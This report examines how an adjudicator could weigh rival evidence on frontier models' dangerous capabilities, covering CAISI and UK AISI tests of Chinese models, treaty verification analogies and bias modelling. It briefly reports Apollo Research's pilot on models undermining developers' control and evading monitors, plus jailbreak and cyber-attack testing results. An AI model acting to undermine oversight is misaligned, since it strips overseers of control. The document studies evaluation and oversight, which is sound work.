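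Apollo Research's pilot looks for evidence against four claims: that training didn't reward models for undermining their developers' control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo has argued more generally that developers should have third parties either examine a model's training directly or verify the developer's safety claims about it.

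The same design could work for dangerous capabilities. A developer might claim that nobody spending less than $100,000 on elicitation could get its model above 45% on a given set of cyber tasks. An outside team would then try with that budget. If the team got the model to 60% on sound tasks, with enough attempts to rule out luck, the claim would be false, and nobody would need to decide how biased the developer was. If the team failed, the result would support the claim only to the extent that the team had used the money well.

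Having an outside adjudicator judge a developer's claim makes good use of the adjudicator's limited time, but it also lets the developer choose the question, as drug companies do when they test a new drug against a weak comparator. A developer could make a narrow claim that is easy to defend, so the adjudicator should write the claim or at least approve it.

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states an objection to embedded evaluation. To establish anything about a model, an outsider working inside a company still has to run a test or examine records, and then show other people enough to support the conclusion.

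The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in shows that outside investigators can get access to more material than they have time to examine properly. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated inside OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they first had two days on site and ended up with six. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. One of the three later said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

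Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance so that readers can tell how far an audit relied on the developer's word. They place the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest level. They say the top two levels aren't yet feasible, including the highest, at which an auditor could rule out material deception by the company. Until that changes, even a careful outside report will depend partly on the developer having supplied the right model and complete records.

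### What developers must do

Few rules require developers to give outsiders access, and those that do mostly cover safety practices. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) summarises the new American laws.

| Rule | What it requires of developers | What it requires of outside testers |
|---|---|---|
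| EU Code of Practice | Independent assessment in certain situations, for companies that sign | Independence from the developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audits of large developers' catastrophic-risk assessments, from 2028 | Appropriate qualifications |
| California SB 813 | Nothing | Proof of expertise, independence and documented methods, for those seeking state designation |
| California AB 1405 | Nothing | Registration of AI auditors with the state by 2029 |
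| White House accord | A voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator | Independence from the developer |

The EU's AI Act only recommends outside evaluators, according to KPBS. Koivula and Tlaie note that the Code, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act, requires independent assessment in specified situations.

An audit of a company's safety practices needn't include a capability test. An auditor could confirm that a developer followed its own procedure without checking whether the procedure would have found a danger. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI counts its new assessments towards its commitments under the White House accord, although the assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months by organisations that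 the Department of Commerce licenses. Kalkar and colleagues argue that without such a law, independent evaluation relies on the goodwill of a few companies. Some of the group work for organisations that could gain business from stronger rules, but Reuters' account of the negotiations supports their argument.

### What would show that outside tests are the better guide

The most direct evidence would come from cases where a developer and an outside tester disagreed before a release and later testing settled the matter. If the outsider was right in 15 of 20 such cases, the chance of doing that well by luck would be only about 2%. But later testers have better tools, so whoever said "above" will tend to look right. An outsider who said "above" about every model would do well by this count. Researchers should therefore also count the cases where the outsider said "below" and the developer said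 "above", and limit the later tests to tools that existed at the time.

Developers could measure quite cheaply how short access periods affect test results. They could give two equally skilled outside teams the same frozen model, randomly assigning one team four business days and the other 20. If the longer tests scored 10 points higher on average across many models, an adjudicator would know roughly how much to distrust a four-day result. If the scores were about the same, testers' complaints about time would matter less than they seem to.

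Researchers could test the effect of payment in a similar way, with the developer paying one team and a pooled fund paying the other. They could study the effect of publication rights without an experiment, by comparing the lists of finished and published tests under contracts that require the developer's approval to publish and contracts that don't. If unfavourable results went unpublished mainly where approval was required, an adjudicator should treat the reports published under those contracts as the developer's selection, however independent the testers were.

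## Evidence supplied by governments

A government that tests a foreign rival's model can publish an unfavourable result without the developer's approval, but it may also want the result to be unfavourable. Since 2025 the United States has tested Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This report uses the older name because the tests were published under it.

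### American tests of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models and to assess "adversary" systems more generally. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the first in September 2025. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made clear which result he preferred. He thanked the President, said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

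| Published | Model tested | Compared with | Main finding on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best US model ahead on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model so far, still behind leading US ones |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind |
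| July 2026 (with the UK) | Kimi K3 | Unnamed US models, GLM-5.2 | "Significantly below" the best cyber models |

The first evaluation used 19 benchmarks and covered more than capability. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models. CAISI also measured how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI built its own test for this because no standard one existed. An adjudicator deciding on a capability threshold can set aside the results on censorship and Lutnick's statement. The success rates came with a 69-page report that others could examine.

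In CAISI's (2025) December evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking scored well below GPT-5 on a set of cyber exercises (40% against 73.5%) but slightly above it on one mathematics test (93.1% against 91.8%). An agency that only wanted to make American models look good could have left out the mathematics test.

#### Where the eight months come from

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most useful of the four because DeepSeek had published its own scores. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

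CAISI gave V4 nine tests. Averaging its published scores in two groups shows where the disagreement lies:

| | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tests of science, mathematics and bug-fixing | 92% | 87% | 88% |
| Two tests that CAISI built (cyber, and translating software between programming languages) and the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 | 76% | 56% | 41% |

DeepSeek's claim to match Opus 4.6 holds up well on the first six tests. The eight-month gap comes mostly from the other three. CAISI weights five subject areas equally, and if those weights apply to the nine tests V4 took, those three tests count for half of the total.

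One explanation is that V4's training had prepared it for well-known tests, in which case the unfamiliar ones are a better guide to its ability. Neither CAISI's software test nor the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles were public. The other explanation is that an American agency built tests on which American models do well. CAISI took some precautions against this. It says it fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings, gave every model the same harness and budget, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

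These precautions are good, and better than those most developers report. But nobody outside CAISI held the list of benchmarks beforehand, so readers can't verify when it was set. Reproducing a multiple-choice score is also weak evidence that a harness suits a model on long tasks. The cyber score of 32% is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and inferred the results of the rest from a statistical model.

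CAISI's statistical model treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. This lets CAISI compare models that took different tests, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. That assumption seems doubtful for V4, which beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but lost badly on the software test. An adjudicator with a cyber threshold should therefore ask for the cyber results and ignore the overall ability score.

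#### Which way Washington leans

Different parts of the US government have different interests in these results. Lutnick wanted Chinese models to look weak. In November 2026 a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another committee warned that the "near-frontier performance" of Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, was helping them spread through the American economy. The report recommends building an American alternative, and the case for one is stronger if the Chinese models are capable. Part of the report's evidence is in a classified annex.

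In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, observes that evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up. American officials can use either claim.

Some of CAISI's findings have gone against the Commerce Department's message. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. An agency under orders to reach a particular verdict could easily have left out the 2026 comparison, so its inclusion counts in CAISI's favour.

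#### Kimi K3 and the unnamed Americans

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, within a week of its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two exercises. In one, the model had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, but it never reached the most serious stage, running code of its own choosing on the target. The best American models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

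The other exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5.

The agencies didn't name the American models, as Shen (2026) pointed out in the South China Morning Post article *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Those models averaged 76.2% on the Chrome exercise, but readers can't check the average without knowing which models it covers. The agencies also tested the American models with their safeguards off, in versions the public can't get.

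For a decision about a threshold, K3's completion of the whole network attack in one of ten attempts matters more than how it compares with the American models. With only ten attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. "Significantly below" the American models is a fair summary of K3's relative performance, but a model can be well behind others and still exceed a fixed threshold.

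#### What the government may stop publishing

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials asking them to let CAISI keep publishing. His letter describes a 2 June executive order that directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The same agencies decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when to share an assessment with developers and researchers.

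The K3 assessment appeared seven weeks later, so publication did not stop altogether. But the government could now publish its findings on Chinese models while classifying those on American ones. No precaution within a single test could fix this kind of selective reporting. An adjudicator could ask the government for a list of every model it has tested, with dates, even if the scores stay secret.

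Speed would also be a problem. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese model release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The UK's Institute needs one to two weeks for its lightest tests. Contrary to the think tank's aim, three days of testing would tend to make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

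#### China's reply

Beijing's best-known public replies are about how Chinese companies built their models, rather than how the models score. American officials accuse the companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's commerce ministry denied this and added that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that in September the foreign ministry dismissed an American intelligence advisory on the subject as smears. Neither reply is relevant to a threshold decision, because a model that can break into a network is equally dangerous regardless of whose outputs it was trained on.

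The Chinese publication Wenhua Zongheng translated the think tank's report and added an introduction, and the business site Huxiu republished both. In the introduction, Wenhua Zongheng warns readers that the text reflects American projections rather than objective facts, but does not identify any score it considers wrong. A Chinese laboratory could give a more useful reply by running the same tests and publishing the results.

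A test by a company in a third country contradicts the ranking. The Israeli security firm A Security had seven models look for flaws in web applications it had built. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them, more than any of five American models, and China's GLM 5.3 tied with the best American one at 86%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. Each application contained 14 flaws, so DeepSeek's lead was one flaw, 13 to 12. The models worked inside the firm's own four-agent harness, and none of them came from Anthropic. These limits make the result weak evidence that Chinese models lead, but it is still decent evidence that the ranking depends on the task.

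### Four months or eight

The UK's AI Security Institute made its own estimate of the gap in July 2026. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. The gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

The Institute measures an open model's lag by finding the older closed model whose scores it matches. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models four months older, and V4 Pro matched one five months older. On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best cyber models even when it was new. The headline range therefore understates V4 Pro's lag on long attacks.

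Epoch AI estimates a gap of about four months for open-weight models in general. More recently, it found a gap of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article also cites a September 2026 Mozilla estimate of three to six months and suggests the gap may since have widened to as much as nine.

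| Source | Gap | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own scores | 2 months | V4 Pro against US models, on tests DeepSeek chose |
| Epoch AI | 4 months | Open-weight models from any country, general ability |
| UK AISI | 4 to 7 months | Two Chinese open-weight models, cyber only |
| CAISI | 8 months | Best Chinese models against best US models, five subject areas |

These figures can't simply be averaged, and they contradict each other less than they seem to. Open models and Chinese models overlap but aren't the same group, since OpenAI's gpt-oss is also open. The figures also express a gap in ability as a length of time, which depends on how fast the leading models were improving. An open model 40 points behind the leaders on some index is 4 months behind if the leaders have lately gained 10 points a month, but 8 months behind if they have gained 5 a month.

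#### What agreement adds

All four sources place the Chinese models behind. Their agreement is stronger evidence than it would be if they all had the same stake, because DeepSeek gains from a small gap and the American government has often wanted a large one. An adjudicator can be fairly confident of anything both sides concede. DeepSeek's own scores did not put V4 ahead of the newest American models, and CAISI's put it no more than about eight months behind. The true gap in general ability probably lies between the two estimates, but it may not.

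Agreement between the British and American institutes is weaker evidence than agreement between independent testers would be. Britain has a smaller stake in the ranking because it has no developer like DeepSeek or OpenAI to protect. But the two institutes ran the K3 tests together, so if the simulated network has a flaw that holds back Chinese models, both will report the same wrong result. If two testers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases. That rises to about 5% if half of each tester's errors come from a flaw in something they share.

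The Institute also admits that it probably underestimates open models slightly, because it made no special effort to draw out their abilities. Giving each model ten attempts may also understate what an attacker could do with V4 Pro, which is much cheaper to run. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one with the American model. The extra attempts would help at any step that V4 Pro gets past occasionally.

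### Why open weights make a rival's evidence usable

Anyone with enough computing power can download DeepSeek V4 Pro and test it again. CAISI ran it on rented processors, and an adjudicator could do the same for as long as it liked, with the safeguards removed. Once people have copies, the developer can't withdraw the model or quietly replace it with a weaker version. Moonshot released K3's weights after the joint assessment, as TechInformed notes, so outsiders can now repeat that part of the work too.

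Being able to rerun tests on a model's published weights matters more than whom to trust. If CAISI exaggerates the danger of a Chinese open-weight model, China can show it by running the same tests on the same weights, and an American laboratory can do likewise if DeepSeek understates the danger. Both sides know this before they publish, so each has a reason to be careful that the maker of a closed model lacks.

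The check has gaps, however. Outsiders can repeat only half of the K3 comparison, because they can't get the American models without their safeguards. The software test on which V4 Pro did much worse than Opus 4.6 is private, so the most important result is among the hardest to repeat. An independent panel could keep such tasks confidential and run them for both governments.

The adjudicator also cannot be certain from a released model whether the company or its government has kept a stronger one. To find out, the adjudicator would need evidence from inside another country, and two treaty systems have long experience with such evidence.

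### When a state's own figures are faulty: the Kyoto Protocol

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the first climate treaty to bind industrialised countries to emission limits, each country counted its own greenhouse gas emissions. A country gained from a low count because it had to hold an allowance for every tonne it counted. Teams of outside experts reviewed the figures every year.

Article 5.2 of the treaty deals with figures that a country has left out or calculated badly. The reviewers told the country about the problem and gave it time to supply a better estimate. If it didn't, they calculated one themselves, using standard international methods and whatever data they could find, such as fuel sales or the number of cattle. They then multiplied their estimate by a conservativeness factor, which adjusted it to the country's disadvantage. The factor depended on how uncertain that type of estimate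 usually is. For emissions during the treaty's commitment period, it ranged from 1.02, where the uncertainty was 10% or less, to 1.37, where it was over 100%.

Take a country that reports 2.0 million tonnes from its landfills. The reviewers find that it has left out its older sites, and they calculate 2.5 million. Estimates of this kind are uncertain by 30 to 50%, so the factor is 1.12:

2.5 × 1.12 = 2.8 million tonnes

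The country now has to cover 0.8 million tonnes more than it reported: 0.5 million to correct the error, and 0.3 million because it did not supply a proper figure. If the same fault had affected the base year, from which the treaty calculated the country's limit, the reviewers would have multiplied by 0.89 instead. This would also have hurt the country, because a lower base year means a tighter limit.

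A country that disagreed with an adjustment could take the dispute to the treaty's compliance committee, or remove the adjustment by submitting a better estimate later. A country could lose the right to trade allowances if its adjustments exceeded 7% of its total in any year.

The reviewers didn't have to show that anybody had cheated. They applied the same factor to careless and dishonest governments, using a table that the parties had agreed in 2005, before knowing whom it would hurt. This part of the system would work well for AI. Governments could agree that if one of them submits a test of its own company's model without the attempt logs, or with only one attempt per task, the panel will substitute a higher figure until it gets better evidence. The panel also wouldn't have to guess at motive, because a poor test would count against the government whatever the reason for it.

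Kyoto's factors would not suit tests of dangerous capabilities, because they rest on decades of measuring how far emission estimates go wrong, and nobody has measured that for these tests. In the earlier hypothetical case, the developer reported 30% against a threshold of 45%. Even Kyoto's highest factor would raise that only to 41%. Yet when OpenAI fixed two settings in the harness for a set of puzzle games, its model's score nearly tripled. A factor large enough to allow for an increase that large would put almost every model over almost every threshold.

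Reviewers of emissions can also recalculate a government's figures from other records, such as fuel sales. If a government leaves out a landfill, other records of the waste still exist. A panel reviewing a closed AI model has no comparable records from which to calculate a success rate. The best substitute is probably the score of the most similar model that somebody has tested properly.

"Conservative" estimates are also safe only when a government is reporting on its own side. If a panel rounded up every figure to be cautious, a government could damage a rival by submitting poor evidence against it. Kyoto avoided this because a bad figure counted against the country that supplied it. An AI panel should follow the same principle and give a vague accusation less weight, not more.

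### When states inform on each other: the Iran file

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It has no spies of its own, but member states can give it intelligence. In 2005 one of them, widely reported to be the United States, gave it more than a thousand pages about alleged weapons research in Iran, including engineering drawings, videos and letters. The United States had been accusing Iran for years and had obvious reasons to want others to believe the accusation.

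In March 2003, shortly before the United States invaded Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that government-supplied documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Its staff had compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with those of genuine letters from Niger's government.

#### How the Agency tested it

The Iran documents took a decade. In a report of November 2011, the Agency described what it had compared them with:

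- **Other governments.** More than ten member states had supplied information on procurement, travel, finances and manufacturing.
- **Its own work.** It had satellite images and records of its inspections, and its staff had interviewed people involved in the nuclear black market and a foreign expert who had worked in Iran.
- **Iran itself.** Iran had confirmed some of the names, places and events in the documents while denying that they had anything to do with nuclear weapons.

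The Agency found that the sources were consistent on technical content, people, organisations and dates, and judged the information credible overall. This consistency is stronger evidence than the number of governments that agree, because governments can repeat one another. It is hard to forge a thousand pages that also match purchases and journeys the forger doesn't know about.

Iran called the documents forgeries. It objected that they were electronic files, which are easy to alter, and that it had not received copies of much of what it was supposed to answer. The complaint about copies was fair, because the states that supplied the material had restricted what the Agency could show, and the Agency reported that this made its discussions with Iran harder. But Iran had weakened its position by agreeing that parts of the documents were accurate. Those were the parts to rely on first, under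 the rule that the International Court applies to statements against a party's interest.

#### What it concluded in 2015

As part of the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to answer the remaining questions. The Agency took samples at Parchin, a military site where member states said Iran had built a chamber for explosive tests. Iran said it had used the building in question to store chemicals. The samples contained two particles of natural uranium that appeared to be man-made, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there. The Agency found that the evidence didn't support Iran's account of the building. It also found that Iran's extensive work at the site since 2012 had seriously undermined the Agency's ability to check.

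In its final assessment that December, the Agency concluded that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003, and some activities after that. It found the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring certain skills, and it had no credible indications of such work after 2009. It also judged that a uranium-processing design in the documents was technically flawed and of lower quality than what Iran already had.

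The International Atomic Energy Agency split the accusation against Iran into claims about particular activities and years, and gave each its own degree of confidence. Neither side got the verdict it wanted, because the accusers had been right that there was a programme, but Iran could point out that nobody had found a bomb or diverted material. An adjudicator could treat a charge that a rival's model is "dangerous" the same way, by asking which ability the charge refers to, which version of the model was tested, and when.

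In 2018 Israel, an enemy of Iran, publicly named a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran, as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there the next year and found particles of processed uranium. Israel's motives for naming the site hardly mattered after that, because the inspectors had their own evidence of nuclear material there.

### A capability leaves no dust

Suppose a government tells an adjudicator that a rival state has a secret model well above the cyber threshold, but says it can't reveal how it knows. The accusation alone is weak evidence. If the adjudicator starts with a 30% probability that the claim is true, and this government would make the claim in 90% of cases where it was true and 60% where it was false, the probability rises to 39%. If investigators then confirm a detail that is four times as likely to turn up when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability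 rises to 72%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the Agency spent its time on details.

Some details could be checked for AI much as they were for Iran. Training a leading model takes many processors and a lot of electricity, which leave purchase records and heat that satellites can detect. Former employees can also testify. Such evidence can establish that somebody had the means to build a powerful model, but not what the model can do, which is what the threshold depends on.

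Swabs can detect uranium in a building's dust years after the owner has cleaned it, but the owner of an AI model can delete the file or hand inspectors a weaker model. Recovering a copy would provide better evidence than any swab, because every laboratory could test the complete model at once. Laboratories testing the same file could still get very different scores with different harnesses, whereas those measuring the same uranium particle should agree on what it is. A state could also honestly declare a model below a capability threshold and find it above the threshold a year later, with the file unchanged, because somebody had written better tools for it.

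An intelligence service might well offer a captured log of the model breaking into a test network. Investigators could replay the commands to see whether the attack works. If it does, they know somebody devised a working attack, but a skilled human could have written the log.

The remaining option is to have the accused state run its model in front of inspectors on tasks the model has not seen. The state would have every reason to let the model do badly, and the inspectors would need to confirm that it was the right model, which no treaty yet gives anyone the means to do. A poor result would therefore prove little, though a refusal to take the test could count against the state if the inspectors had offered to protect its secrets. Without such access, an adjudicator who hears an accusation about a closed foreign model has a reason to demand a test but very little basis for a finding.

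## One disputed file weighed in four ways

A government that accuses a foreign developer may also send a test result, which the adjudicator can compare with the developer's own figure. Suppose a capability threshold is a 50% success rate on a certain kind of cyber task. A model is on limited release, its developer wants to release it widely, and the adjudicator receives three results. All the figures in this example are invented, including the sizes of the biases.

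| Supplier | Success rate | Standard error | Tasks | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 40% | 2 points | 600 | Wants a low score |
| Outside tester | 48% | 5 points | 100 | Neutral, but had only a few days' access |
| Rival government | 62% | 4 points | 150 | Wants a high score |

The developer's result and the rival government's result are 22 points apart. If chance were the only source of error, the typical gap would be about 4.5 points, and a gap of 22 would occur less than one time in a million. At least one of the results must be biased, or the two parties were measuring different things.

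### Putting bias into the calculation

Statisticians who pool medical studies have a method for this problem. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, treat each study's result as a sum (this is Rebecca Turner, not the Erick Turner who studied antidepressant trials):

result = true rate + bias + chance error

Nobody knows the bias, so the adjudicator describes it with two numbers: its expected size, *b*, and a standard deviation, *u*, for how far the real bias might be from that. With *s* for the standard error, the estimate of the true rate is

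estimate = Σ w(result − b) / Σ w, where w = 1/(s² + u²)

The adjudicator subtracts the expected bias from each result, then gives less weight to more uncertain results, whether the uncertainty comes from chance or bias. The standard error of the combined estimate is 1/√Σw.

Take an adjudicator who thinks that both interested parties' results could be off by about 10 points in either direction. The expected bias is then zero and *u* is 10. The developer's weight is 1/(2² + 10²) = 0.0096, the rival's is 1/(4² + 10²) = 0.0086, and the outside tester's is 1/5² = 0.04. The estimate is

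(0.0096 × 40 + 0.04 × 48 + 0.0086 × 62) / 0.0582 = 48.8%

with a standard error of 4.1 points. The threshold is 0.3 standard errors above the estimate, and a normal curve puts 38% of the probability beyond that point.

This uses a flat prior, meaning the adjudicator treated every success rate as equally likely before opening the file. The earlier single-report example instead started from a 30% probability of danger. An adjudicator who expects a particular rate, perhaps from the previous model's results, can enter that expectation as a fourth result with its own standard error.

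Turner and colleagues also separate faults inside a study from differences between what it measured and what the decision-maker wants to know. If the threshold refers to one attempt per task and the rival government allowed five, its test could be faultless and still give the wrong number. Some biases are proportional to the model's true success rate. A harness that loses a fifth of the model's successes lowers a 50% rate to 40%, but a 10% rate only to 8%. The example leaves this out and assumes the three biases are independent.

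### The four answers

| View | What the adjudicator assumes | Estimate | Chance that the true rate is above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge only the method | No fault in any of the methods, so no bias | 44.8% | 0.1% |
| Discount for the source | Bias of unknown direction in both interested results (standard deviation 10) | 48.8% | 38% |
| Read the direction of the interest | Expected bias of −8 for the developer and +8 for the rival (standard deviation 5 each) | 49.5% | 44% |
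| Count only registered, repeatable results | Only the outside tester filed its plan in advance | 48.0% | 34% |

The last three views give similar answers partly because the two interested parties want opposite things. Without the rival government's result, discounting would give a 21% chance that the model is above the threshold, and reading the direction of the interest would give 29%.

The first row is somewhat unfair to the method-only view. The 0.1% is what an adjudicator would get by checking each test separately, finding no fault, and pooling the results at face value. A good judge of method would see that chance can't explain the 22-point gap and would look for the cause. If they found none, the usual remedy in medical statistics would be to add the same extra uncertainty to all three results, enough to account for the disagreement. Here that is about 12 points, which gives an estimate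 of 49.8% and a 49% chance that the model is above the threshold.

### What moves the answer

Taken at face value, the developer's result gets 71% of the weight because the developer ran by far the most tasks. Allowing for a bias of about 10 points cuts that share to 17%, and the 600 tasks then carry about as much information as 23 tasks in an unbiased test. Allowing for a bias of even about 2 points in the results from parties with a stake would raise the chance of danger from 0.1% to 6%. The 0.1% figure was so low because it assumed that running 600 tasks reduced every kind of error, but running more tasks reduces only random error.

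Turner and colleagues saw the same thing in real data when they reanalysed eight studies of an injection that prevents a blood-type complication in pregnancy. Adjusting for bias hardly changed the overall estimate of the benefit but almost tripled its variance. The largest study lost the most information. Even before they had adjusted for every bias, its results carried only about a quarter of the information they had seemed to carry.

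Once the adjudicator allows for some bias, the exact size of the discount matters little. With a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 10, the chance of danger is 34%, and with 20 points it is 36%. The outside test now has most of the weight, so its faults matter more. If the short access lowered the tester's score by 5 points, the corrected estimate from that test alone is 53%, and the chance of danger rises from 34% to 73%. The same correction raises the discounting view's answer from 38% to 70%. An adjudicator could learn more by asking the tester what it had no time to try than by spending weeks arguing over how far to trust the developer.

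The direction of a bias matters more than the size of a discount. If the developer had wanted to impress customers, its expected bias would be +8 instead of −8, and the 44% in the table would fall to 3%. An adjudicator who finds both motives equally likely should set the expected bias at zero and widen the uncertainty to √(8² + 5²), or 9.4 points. This is almost the same as the treatment in the discounting row, so discounting amounts to correcting for a bias whose direction is unknown.

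If the tester borrowed the developer's harness, their biases wouldn't be independent, and the formula would count one harness fault as two separate findings that the model is weak.

### Whether the bias figures are guesses

An obvious objection is that somebody made up the 8 and the 10, since nobody has measured developers' bias on tests of dangerous abilities.

Experts aren't very good at judging bias even in medicine, where they have far more evidence to work with. *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases* describes an experiment with pairs of trials, each chosen because a statistical model rated one trial much more biased than the other. Assessors who read detailed summaries called the two equally biased in 68% of pairs. When they did pick one, their choice matched the model's 79% of the time for blinding but only 56% of the time, close to chance,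 for missing outcome data.

Every way of handling the file involves a guess about bias. Taking the developer's result at face value amounts to guessing that its bias is exactly zero, while throwing it out amounts to guessing that the bias could be so large that we learn nothing from 600 tasks. Turner and colleagues similarly argue that reviewers already make stronger judgements when they exclude some studies on fairly arbitrary grounds and treat the rest as perfect. If the guess is stated as a figure, others can at least change it and see whether the conclusion changes.

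Their procedure also makes the guesses more disciplined. Assessors first fill in a checklist of each study's faults. They then imagine that the treatment does nothing, and mark the range of apparent effects that each fault might produce. They set each range so that the truth is twice as likely to be inside it as outside, ideally without seeing the results. For the invented file, an assessor could imagine that the model's true rate is 50% and mark the range of scores that the developer's harness and stopping rule might have produced. A range of 40 to 60% corresponds to the standard deviation of 10.

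Four assessors did this separately for the pregnancy studies and reached similar conclusions. They were the paper's own authors, though, so they may have agreed more than a mixed panel would. For politically sensitive decisions, they recommend that the interested parties approve the assessors in advance and that the completed judgements be public. As data accumulates, it can also replace the guesses. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis* (Rhodes, Savović and colleagues, 2019) combines experts' opinions with measured biases from earlier trials.

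#### A correction that caused a diplomatic dispute

The United States once had to guess the bias in its own estimates when comparing them with a numerical limit. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and American agencies estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves. In 1988, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment explained that hot rock under the Nevada test site absorbs much of an explosion's energy, while the cold rock under the main Soviet site transmits it well. A formula based on Nevada tests therefore made Soviet tests look too large.

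*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that a scientific panel accepted in 1977 that the estimates needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test. During the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Critics on the other side thought there should have been no correction. The Heritage Foundation complained in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow.

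The evidence favours the larger correction. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests, depending on the method, had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that about as many American tests did when measured the same way. Random error would produce roughly this result if both countries were testing close to the limit.

The panel was wrong to skew its estimate out of caution, because a skewed estimate misleads everyone who uses it for something else. If missing a violation is worse than making a false accusation, that difference belongs in the decision about how much evidence to require.

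### What follows from 38% or 44%

Neither figure is a ruling. The adjudicator still has to choose between restricting the model, as if it were above the threshold, and clearing it. Let *p* be the chance that the model is above, *R* the cost of restricting a model that is really below, and *C* the cost of clearing one that is really above. Restricting has an expected cost of (1 − p)R and clearing has an expected cost of pC, so restricting is cheaper when

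p > R / (R + C)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains how the same reasoning produces standards of proof for courts. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court needs a 90% probability of guilt. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they might be in a civil case, it needs 50%.

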